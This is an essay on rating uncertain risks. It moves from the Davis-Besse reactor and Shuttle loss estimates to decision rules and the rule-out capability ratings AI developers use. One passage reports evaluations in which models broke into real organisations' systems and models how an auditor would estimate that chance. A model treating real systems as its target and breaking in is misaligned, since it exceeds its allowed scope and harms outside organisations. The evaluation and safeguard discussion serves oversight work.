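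The review is not evidence that the study's central estimate was too low, as Harold Lewis, who chaired the review group, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., compared the review with earlier ones by the electricity industry's research institute and concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper that compared the study with operating experience, the institute held that the bounds were not necessarily "greatly understated", which is hard to reconcile with a 13-fold correction.

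In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported the method, and told staff to use the study mainly to compare accident paths.

### A missing inspection at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had metal tubes called nozzles running through the lid of its reactor vessel. A crack around a nozzle could make it break off and shoot out, leaving a hole through which cooling water would escape. After cracked nozzles turned up at another plant in 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the reactor shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

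GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) gives the fullest account of what followed. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and three had the kind of crack that can eject a nozzle. FirstEnergy had not recently inspected all of its nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. Any leak would have broken the plant's operating rules and allowed the NRC to order a shutdown. But the NRC decided it needed direct proof of a leak, which only an inspection during a shutdown could provide.

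Under this standard, a lack of evidence counted as a reason to carry on. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate from a short record, adds one imaginary case of each outcome. Six cracked reactors out of six then become seven out of eight, so the chance that Davis-Besse also had cracks was nearly 90 per cent, and the lack of an inspection there did not lower it.

NRC staff instead drafted a shutdown order on the ground that a hazard might exist. In September they had concluded that the plant failed four of the five safety principles they applied. At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked what the company could do to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand, and shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One official called the measures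 "window dressing". Staff thought the assigned operator would reduce the risk significantly, but later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had largely wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found no records that could settle the matter. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account, quotes the staff's own explanation that "sufficient information is available to justify operation" until February.

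### The estimate behind the delay

The NRC's risk estimate had two parts. Staff put the frequency of an accident caused by an ejected nozzle at 2 × 10⁻² a year, or one in 50. For the probability that such an accident would damage the core, they used FirstEnergy's figure of 2.7 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two gives:

ΔCDF = 2 × 10⁻² × 2.7 × 10⁻³ = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The NRC calculated that the seven extra weeks added about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. (Direct conversion gives about 7 × 10⁻⁶.) Either figure would be White on the scale for findings.

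Even this estimate exceeded the limits in the NRC's guidance. The agency normally refused permanent changes that added a risk of more than 10⁻⁵ a year, and its suggested limit for temporarily relaxing a plant's rules was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the estimate. Officials replied that seven weeks was a short time and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. Some officials relied on the estimate when they accepted the delay, and another ignored it. A better estimate might therefore not have changed the decision.

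GAO hired three engineering professors to check the calculation, and they concluded that it was too low mainly because it left out corrosion. The cooling water contained boric acid, which can corrode the steel lid. NRC staff apparently believed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave a harmless dry deposit. Yet French operators had seen this kind of corrosion in the previous decade, and NRC staff accepted in an internal 1994 memo that it could happen. They expected the corrosion to take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid, so they did not treat cracking as an urgent problem.

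Staff had also not estimated the uncertainty. The professors thought an honest range would have been wide enough to make the figure's usefulness questionable.

Other reassuring signs at the plant were weak evidence of safety. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, but FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak that caused the worst corrosion was only 0.025 gallons a minute. Inspectors had seen clogged air filters and acid deposits on the lid but had not recognised what they could mean. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less.

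In March 2002, after the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the six-inch steel lid, down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. Engineers had never meant the lining to hold back the pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

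The NRC rated the finding Red in May 2003 (*Final Significance Determination for a Red Finding*, 2003). The threshold for Red is about 20 times the estimate for the seven-week delay. The two measure slightly different things, because the Red finding covered the failures that led to both the cracks and the corrosion, which had probably been under way for several years.

The Davis-Besse case only partly supports the argument against best-estimate rating. The staff could have assumed a leak even under the NRC's later rule that every assumption needs an observable basis, because of what had happened at the six similar reactors. They also had evidence that corrosion was possible, though not of how far it had gone. An analyst who doubled every number in the calculation, as a crude form of conservative bounding, would have raised the estimate fourfold and still missed the corrosion.

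### One loss in 100,000 flights

NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle are a starker example of false reassurance. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a single flight. Working engineers put it at around one in 100, and managers at around one in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

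On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case burning a third of the way through a seal. Because the seal had held, NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to burn at all, so the damage showed that something was wrong.

NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 per cent at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate. However, the managers' figure may not have been a sincere estimate. Feynman suggested that they might have given it to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might have believed it because they were out of touch with their engineers.

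### Which way AI forecasts have erred

Forecasts of AI progress have been both too low and too high. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI systems would do by June 2022 on a set of competition mathematics problems. The central forecast was about 13 per cent, and the best system scored about 50 per cent. The forecasters also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, but they overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. Both kinds of error could lead someone rating a safeguard to underestimate the hazard, by expecting AI systems to be less capable and protections to be stronger than they turn out to be.

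In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave AI about a 9 per cent chance of performing at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Generalists with strong forecasting records gave it about 2 per cent. Two developers' systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

Predictions that AI would soon replace people have often been premature. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still depended on radiologists five years later.

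These examples are too few to establish a general rate of error, but they suggest that forecasters can expect AI to pass a test later than it does and to do a job sooner than it does, since a system that passes a test may still be unable to do everything a job requires. Test results may be a fair guide to whether a model could help an attacker who already has the other skills, but may be a poor guide to whether it could help one who needs it to do everything. In both cases, testing the current model provides better evidence than correcting an old forecast.

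### Evaluations that reached real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had led to breaches of real organisations. Evaluations test what a model can do, and developers normally try to keep risky ones away from outside systems. How would an auditor have rated such a misconfiguration before anyone knew of a breach?

Suppose the auditor thought that a breach in a test run required three steps: the model had to find the outside connection, treat a real system as part of its task, and succeed in breaking in. If each had a probability of one in ten and they were independent, the chance of a breach would be one in 1,000 per run. But a model that is good at finding ways into systems, and believes it should, may be likely to take all three steps. If the first step made the others almost certain, the chance would be close to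 one in ten. This is the same problem as with the control rods, and using a square root to choose a value between the two estimates would hide it.

The auditor would also have to consider the number of runs. If the chance of a breach is one in 1,000 per run, 500 runs give a 39 per cent chance of at least one. An auditor might call the misconfiguration minor after rating a single run, but not after rating the whole series.

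Conservative bounding would have given a high rating without this arithmetic. But a count of breaches doesn't measure how many harmless misconfigurations an auditor would have over-rated to catch the serious ones.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

An accident path missing from an estimate looks obvious once people know how the case ended. GAO's consultants knew about the cavity when they criticised the NRC for leaving out corrosion. The French experience shows that the warning was available beforehand, but NRC staff also had to judge many other possible hazards that did not materialise. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft did not give a balanced picture of the NRC's actions.

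A fair reviewer would ask what the staff could have known on the day of the decision. GAO could not fully answer that, because the NRC had kept no record of key meetings and had taken a year to explain its decision in writing. GAO therefore declined to judge whether the decision was reasonable. If auditors of AI developers record their estimate, its range and the accident paths they left out when they assign a rating, later reviewers can tell bad judgement from bad luck.

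Disasters are also a biased sample, because investigators write long reports about a corroded reactor or a lost spacecraft but seldom about a low estimate that proved right. NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year, so one bad case cannot show that realistic estimates are usually too low.

The absence of an accident does not prove that a risk estimate was right. If a plant's true accident risk were one in 1,000 a year, and analysts had estimated one in 100,000, the plant would still have a 99 per cent chance of running for ten years without an accident, and nobody would learn that the estimate was a hundred times too low. Analysts can learn more from events that happen often enough to count, such as pump failures or, at an AI developer, filters that stop working and tests that reach systems they should not. If auditors predict how often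 these events will occur and compare the predictions with the full record, they can find out before a serious accident whether their estimates tend to be too low.

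## Deciding which error to risk

A record of past predictions takes years to build, and auditors have to rate current findings without one. Since they may rate a finding too high or too low, they need to decide how likely a serious hazard must be to justify a high rating.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose there are only two ratings, serious and minor, and *p* is the probability that the finding is truly serious. C_over is the extra loss from rating a minor finding serious instead of minor, and C_under is the extra loss from rating a serious finding minor instead of serious.

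A serious rating is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C_over. A minor rating is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *p* × C_under. The serious rating is the better choice when *p* × C_under is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_over, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the cutoff is 50 per cent. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. The auditor should then give a serious rating even to a finding that is 98 per cent likely to be minor, although most such ratings will turn out to be wrong.

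Under this rule, each choice of statistic also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. An auditor who rates by the median gives a high rating when *p* is above 50 per cent, which makes sense if the two errors are equally bad. Rating by the 95th percentile sets the cutoff at 5 per cent, which makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad. In the earlier dose example, an analyst set three factors at their high values and got a figure that the true dose would exceed in about one case in 450. Using that figure makes sense if a miss is about 449 times as bad as a false alarm. With five factors, the ratio is about 8,500. The analyst may never have considered whether a miss was that much worse.

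### When nobody knows the costs

Auditors who cannot say exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can use the probability to calculate how much worse it would have to be to justify a serious rating. When the classifier's auditors took their 95th percentile to be 100 times their median, the chance that the outage was Yellow or Red came to about 10.5 per cent. A serious rating is then justified if a miss is more than about 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which they can judge without knowing the exact ratio. If the 95th percentile were only ten times the median, the chance would be 0.6 per cent, and a miss would have to be about 160 times as bad.

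Suppose the auditors agree only that the ratio is between 20 and 200. The cutoff is then between 0.5 and 4.8 per cent, so they need to argue only about findings in that range. If they think 20 and 200 are equally likely, they should use the average ratio of 110, which gives a cutoff of 0.9 per cent. Averaging the two cutoffs would give 2.6 per cent, which is too high because the expected loss depends on the average ratio.

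The ratio also depends on whose losses count. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about holding back a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. They use a weight *w* for deaths a drug causes, relative to deaths it prevents. A patient with *w* = 1.5 would refuse a drug that saves 14 people in 100 and kills 10, although four more would survive with it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer a weight of 1. An auditor who expects public blame for a missed disaster, while the developer bears the losses from false alarms, has a similar reason to over-rate severity. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work may be inclined to under-rate it.

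### False alarms that weaken later warnings

So far, the rule treats each finding separately. If a false alarm makes staff respond less to later warnings, which the studies of hospitals and tornadoes support only in part, its cost includes the hazards that they will then miss. Let *d* be the expected number of later serious findings that staff miss because of one false alarm. The full cost of over-rating is C_over + *d* × C_under, and the cutoff becomes:

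*p* > (C_over + *d* × C_under) / (C_over + (1 + *d*) × C_under)

With a cost ratio of 99, a *d* of one in 100 raises the cutoff from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and a *d* of one in ten raises it to about 10 per cent. In the earlier set of 1,000 findings, conservative bounding produced 270 more false flags than best-estimate rating. It lost its advantage if staff missed three serious findings because of those extra flags, which is a *d* of about one in 90.

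Fatigue also limits how far the stakes can lower the cutoff. Without fatigue, a bad enough outcome would justify a serious rating at any probability above zero. But the worse a miss would be, the more harm fatigue does, so the cutoff never falls below *d*/(1 + *d*). If *d* is one in 100, an auditor should not give a serious rating to a finding with less than about a 1 per cent chance of being serious, however bad a miss would be.

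### Three rules for one table

The cost-ratio rule still needs a probability, which is missing under Knightian uncertainty. This term, named after the economist Frank Knight, describes situations where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls this a major blind spot of the cost-benefit analysis that US regulators use. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) describes his conclusion as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

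Two well-known decision rules don't use probabilities. Maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcomes, as *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each possible situation, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The table below gives invented losses for three possible ratings, counting the resources used in the response and any harm. A high rating still leaves a loss of 50 if the finding is serious, because a late response cannot undo all the harm.

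| Rating | Loss if minor | Loss if serious | Expected loss if *p* is 5% | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| Middle | 10 | 60 | 12.5 | 60 | 10 |
| High | 45 | 50 | 45.25 | 50 | 45 |

Expected loss favours the low rating, maximin the high one and minimax regret the middle one.

An auditor who minimises expected loss needs every number in the table and an estimate of the probability *p*, though a rough estimate may be enough. Here the low rating is best whenever *p* is below 20 per cent, and the high rating is best only when *p* is above about 78 per cent.

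To use maximin, the auditor only has to judge which rating has the least bad worst outcome. The drawback is that the rule ignores everything else. An auditor using it would still choose the high rating even if the loss from giving that rating to a minor finding rose from 45 to 59, and even if 999 findings in 1,000 were minor. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive in some cases, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, or when regulators cannot assign probabilities at all.

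Minimax regret requires the sizes of the losses but no probabilities. It often gives a moderate answer, but that answer can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the auditor could also order an emergency recall, with a loss of 200 if the finding is minor and 0 if it is serious. The lowest loss for a serious finding is now 0, so the largest regrets become 100 for the low rating, 60 for the middle, 50 for the high and 200 for the recall. The rule now selects the high rating instead of the middle one, even though the recall is the worst choice by this measure.

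### Two chemicals

Under the cost-ratio rule, *p* comes from the estimate, and caution is applied when setting the cutoff. Nichols and Zeckhauser defended this separation with an example. Chemical A gives a person a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless and a 5 per cent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The overall risk from B is therefore 5 per cent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A. An agency that used upper values would rate B ten times as dangerous as A and would steer people towards A, the greater risk.

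A dislike of risk does not change this. Many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although their expected loss is only $100. They pay extra because losing a house would hurt so much, not because they expect it to burn. With either chemical, a person gets cancer or doesn't, so only the probability matters.

For a whole society, the outcomes do differ. If a million people are exposed, A causes about 100 cancers a year, while B has a 5 per cent chance of causing 1,000. (Nichols and Zeckhauser give 10 and 100, but the risks they state imply ten times as many.) Some people think that many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out, and a few have proposed that the loss grows with the square of the number killed. Nichols and Zeckhauser were sceptical because, if the loss grew that way, preventing a million separate deaths would be worth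 no more than preventing one accident that kills 1,000 people.

But even a regulator who accepts the square rule does not need to inflate the estimate. If the rule applied to these cancers, A would score 100², or 10,000, and B would score 5 per cent of 1,000², or 50,000. The regulator would ban B while reporting its risk honestly, and anyone who disliked the decision could see that it came from the square rule.

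Building caution into both the probability estimate and the cutoff counts it twice. Suppose an auditor thinks a finding has a 0.3 per cent chance of being serious but reports 1.5 per cent to be safe. A manager who has already set the cutoff at 1 per cent, because misses are worse than false alarms, then treats the finding as serious. With estimates inflated fivefold, the effective cutoff is 0.2 per cent, which would be right only if a miss were 499 times as bad as a false alarm. A manager who suspects the inflation might reduce the auditor's figures, but would have to guess by how much.

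### Harm that cannot be undone

Irreversible harm seems to call for more caution than averaging the possible outcomes would justify. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) describes a model by the economists Arrow and Fisher in which nobody yet knows how valuable an undeveloped area will be. In the model, planners should build less than the average forecast suggests, because they can build more later but cannot easily restore what they have destroyed.

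This argument is sound, but it concerns the harm from each error and doesn't change the probability estimate. Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a year of needless oversight, so that a high rating is justified above a probability of 1 per cent. If auditors can discover and lift a mistaken rating within a month, a false alarm does only a twelfth as much harm, and the cutoff falls to about one in 1,200. A big difference in how reversible the two errors are can therefore justify a high rating at a very low probability.

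It does so only if the cautious choice is easier to reverse and better evidence is coming. A regulator can approve a delayed drug later, but the approval won't help patients who died waiting. In the classifier case, the auditors may never find out whether anyone exploited the gap, so a rating they meant to keep for a month could last indefinitely.

### Dislike of unknown odds

Most people prefer a known 50 per cent chance of a prize to an unknown chance that they estimate at 50 per cent. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. If this aversion is reasonable, a poorly understood finding might deserve a higher rating than a well-understood one with the same *p*.

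Viscusi and colleagues surveyed Americans about publicised risks in drinking water. On average, respondents would pay $157 a year to remove traces of prescription drugs. Economists usually value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, paying $157 would make sense if the traces killed about 5,100 Americans a year, roughly as many as died of work injuries in 2017. Scientists had no evidence of a death toll close to that. People who were unsure whether the weedkiller atrazine endangered them would pay $168 a year to remove it, twice as much as those who thought it did not.

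These answers show that the aversion is strong, but not that regulators should follow it. The main reply is that unknown odds give people something to learn. Take a game with two rounds, each with a prize of 1. With a known chance of one half, a player expects to win 1 in total. Now let the chance be unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first round is still worth one half. After a win, the estimated chance of winning again rises to two thirds, and after a loss, it falls to one third, so the player switches back to the known game. The expected total is:

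1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 13/12

The unknown odds are still better if a loss ends the game. The player then expects 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 5/6, compared with 3/4 for the known odds. The chance of surviving both rounds is also higher, at 1/3 instead of 1/4, because surviving the first round is evidence that the game is relatively safe.

The reply assumes that the average chance is correct and that players see the result of each round. Auditors often can't rely on either assumption. The reply does suggest that they should investigate poorly understood findings first, which is different from rating them higher.

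### Fat tails

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted officials to act on the mean. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that for some risks the mean has no finite value. He calls a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than exponentially.

Weitzman's argument starts from the fact that past data describe ordinary outcomes much better than extreme ones. If analysts must also estimate how widely outcomes vary, extremes become more likely than they would be on a normal curve with a known spread. He also assumed that each further loss does more harm as society approaches ruin. The harm can then grow faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected loss rises without limit as analysts include worse outcomes. Capping the worst loss prevents this, but the result then depends on a cap that nobody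 can justify.

Weitzman called this "dismal theorem" a generalised precautionary principle. He put the chance of eventual global warming above 20°C at about 1 per cent, but admitted the figure was extremely crude. He restricted the argument to risks with no clear limit on the damage, and said he did not know how much extra caution it required.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. If ruin is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000, which nobody would do. Using a simplified version of the theorem, he showed that its conclusion requires either a very fat tail or extreme risk aversion. He estimated the tail from economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950 and judged that it was not fat enough. But those countries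 could trade with others or receive aid, and the data include no worldwide collapse, the outcome in dispute.

More data may not settle this. As Dethier points out in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, both economists accepted that nobody knows how unlikely the worst outcomes are. They disagreed about whether an analysis should include outcomes whose probability is unknown.

Nordhaus also suggested checking whether the best policy stops changing as rarer events are considered. Planners deciding how far from a fault line to allow building can first consider earthquakes expected once in 100 years, then once in 1,000 years, and so on. If the safe distance eventually levels off, the tail matters but the planners can still choose, whereas they have no best policy if the distance keeps growing.

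The classifier's auditors can apply the same test to their mean. With the 95th percentile at 100 times the median, capping the probability of an attack at 3 × 10⁻⁴ gave a mean of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is White. Raising the cap tenfold gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow. Two further tenfold increases give 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the rating stays Yellow. A probability can't exceed 1, so this mean must eventually settle. If the auditors also included the size of the attack and could not say how large it might be, the mean might never settle, and they would have to state which cap they chose and why.

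### When precaution forbids every option

The precautionary principle covers a range of rules for acting before there is proof of harm. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) orders them from weak to strong. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A strong version requires regulation whenever there is a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

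Sunstein objects that the strong version "leads in no directions at all". A country that rejects nuclear power because of possible accidents may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. If a regulator demands more testing of new drugs, fewer patients suffer unexpected side effects, but others die without a treatment that would have helped. Each option carries a plausible risk, so the principle forbids them all. Sunstein says people think it gives guidance because they notice only some of the risks.

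An auditor who tried to follow the strong version would face the same problem. A low rating might leave a dangerous gap open, while a high one might pull engineers away from a worse gap. The auditor would have to compare the two risks, but the principle offers no way to do that.

The weak version survives this objection, and Sunstein defends it. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty before they will accept any cost. The NRC came close to this at Davis-Besse, when it wanted direct proof of a leak. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) describes how the agency also refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. Leaving out a risk has the same effect as estimating it at zero.

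Sunstein also describes versions in between. One adds a safety margin below the level at which harm is known or predicted, and another requires the best available technology unless the operator shows that there is no appreciable risk. Both can be sensible if someone checks the precaution's burdens and the new risks it creates. Defending a moderate principle then involves much the same comparison as applying the cost-ratio rule with misses weighted heavily.

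### Ratings that trigger action

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to estimate risks and officials to decide what to do about them. This division would keep officials from bending the science to suit a policy and scientists from presenting policy choices as facts. But Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that the two jobs overlap in practice. When data are scarce, many choices that look technical are choices about values.

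A rating scheme further blurs the line between estimate and response if each rating has a fixed consequence. The colour of an NRC finding largely determines the inspection that follows, so choosing the estimate nearly decides the response. The agency can keep the two apart to some extent by setting the colour thresholds in advance to reflect how bad it considers each kind of error, then telling analysts to be realistic. But the rating then doesn't reflect how uncertain the estimate is. In an earlier example, two findings had the same median of 10⁻⁷ a year, but one had a 1 in 800,000 chance of being Yellow or Red and the other a 1 in 38 chance. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, only the second finding deserves a serious rating, but a scheme based only on the median would rate both Green.

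The obvious way for an analyst to get a stronger response to the second finding is to raise the estimate, but the realism rule forbids that. Managers may depart from the usual response only after the finding is rated. Auditors of AI developers could instead report the probability that a finding belongs in each band and let someone else set the cutoff. The choice of how to weigh underrating a finding against overrating it would then be visible, and a developer or the public could challenge it.

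Setting a cutoff would not make the estimate neutral. The auditors would still have to choose a curve, decide which paths to harm to include, and judge how far to trust thin evidence. They would also know the cutoff. If it were 1 per cent, an auditor torn between 0.9 and 1.1 would know that the choice decided whether the developer faced months of extra oversight. A reviewer could look for signs that the cutoff had influenced estimates by checking whether past ones cluster just above or below it.

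## How AI developers rate results they cannot settle

AI developers already make decisions of this kind, but they rate a model's capabilities rather than the severity of a finding. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. These tests are often inconclusive, and in such cases Anthropic and OpenAI have applied a rule-out standard, treating a model as past the threshold unless the evidence shows that it is not.

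The rule-out standard is a form of conservative bounding, because the developer acts on the worse of the two possibilities that the evidence allows. But developers use it to rate a model's capability, not the failure of a safeguard. A model can prove dangerous even if its developer neglected no duty, so there may be no finding to rate. The auditors of the inactive classifier could learn from how developers treat unsettled evidence, but they could not apply the developers' ratings directly.

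### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic described two types of test in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model in May 2025. A rule-out test sets a target that any dangerous model should reach, so a model that misses it is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is much harder and usually requires a trial with people, and a model that succeeds has probably crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. A model can therefore score too high to be ruled out as dangerous, even though no one has shown that it is dangerous.

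How much a reassuring result should lower a developer's estimate of danger depends on how reliably the test detects dangerous models. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model is past the threshold, and that four in five harmless models would miss the test's target. If 95 per cent of dangerous models would reach the target, a miss lowers the chance to 1.5 per cent. If only half of them would, perhaps because testers did not draw out the models' full ability, a miss lowers it only to about 13.5 per cent.

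### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic designed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic explained that its policy required them unless it had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" that capability threshold.

In the main trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, which averaged 25 per cent without Claude, 42 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent with the more capable Opus 4. Anthropic divided each assisted score by the unassisted one to get the "uplift". It also had the models attempt two long virology tasks on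 their own.

| Test | Low enough to reassure | High enough to alarm | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 2.8 or less | 5 or more | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | below 0.50 | above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | below 0.50 | above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.72 |

Anthropic did not base its decisions on these limits alone. The uplift from Opus 4 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. Sonnet 4 was above the reassuring range on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic kept it on the lower standard. Anthropic also relied on biosecurity specialists, who found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and Opus 4 substantially riskier in parts of the process. A strict bounding rule could have put both models under ASL-3.

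The trial was too small to measure either model's uplift precisely. Anthropic reported an average unassisted score of 25 per cent, plus or minus 13. If the true average were 12 per cent, the uplift would be about 5.3 for Opus 4 and 3.5 for Sonnet 4. If it were 38 per cent, the uplift for Opus 4 would be only 1.7. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, and Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker test than real attempts.

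Anthropic had decided to use the safeguards before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it wanted to be ready early and to practise running them. The safeguards included programs that block a narrow range of content about biological weapons, rewards for people who report ways around those programs, and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. Anthropic accepted that the programs would sometimes block legitimate requests, and said it might withdraw the safeguards if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

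### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

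The test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. It scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and below the median expert on correcting laboratory protocols. Outside experts thought it could speed up trained researchers considerably, but its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

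OpenAI gave the High rating mainly because small gains were adding up. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and each new one was only slightly better. A developer that checked only whether a model was much more dangerous than the last one could cross the threshold without noticing. Fortune (2025) reported that the rating led OpenAI to add systems that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. A month later OpenAI gave a version of GPT-5 the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

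In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity because the company could no longer rule out that rating. OpenAI had identified three skills that past severe cyberattacks required, and chose a test for each. Passing all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. Earlier models had failed at least one, which helped OpenAI rule out a High rating for them. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three.

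In one test, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counted an attack as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would pass 56 per cent of the time, so this scoring made a high rating more likely. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of a separate set of realistic multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular.

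A small difference in test scores may also have affected the ratings. OpenAI had withheld a High rating from GPT-5.2-Codex because the model was not consistent enough. On the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, that model scored 87 per cent and the newer one scored 90 per cent. The test has 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts.

The rating immediately affected how OpenAI handled some traffic. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* tells developers that automated monitors send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and that OpenAI expects this to affect a very small share of traffic. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. His post did not explain that OpenAI had failed to rule the capability out, which is a weaker claim than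 having found it.

### Astra's 25 days

OpenAI's precaution about GPT-6 Astra led to a definite answer. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every application in which Astra could act on its own.

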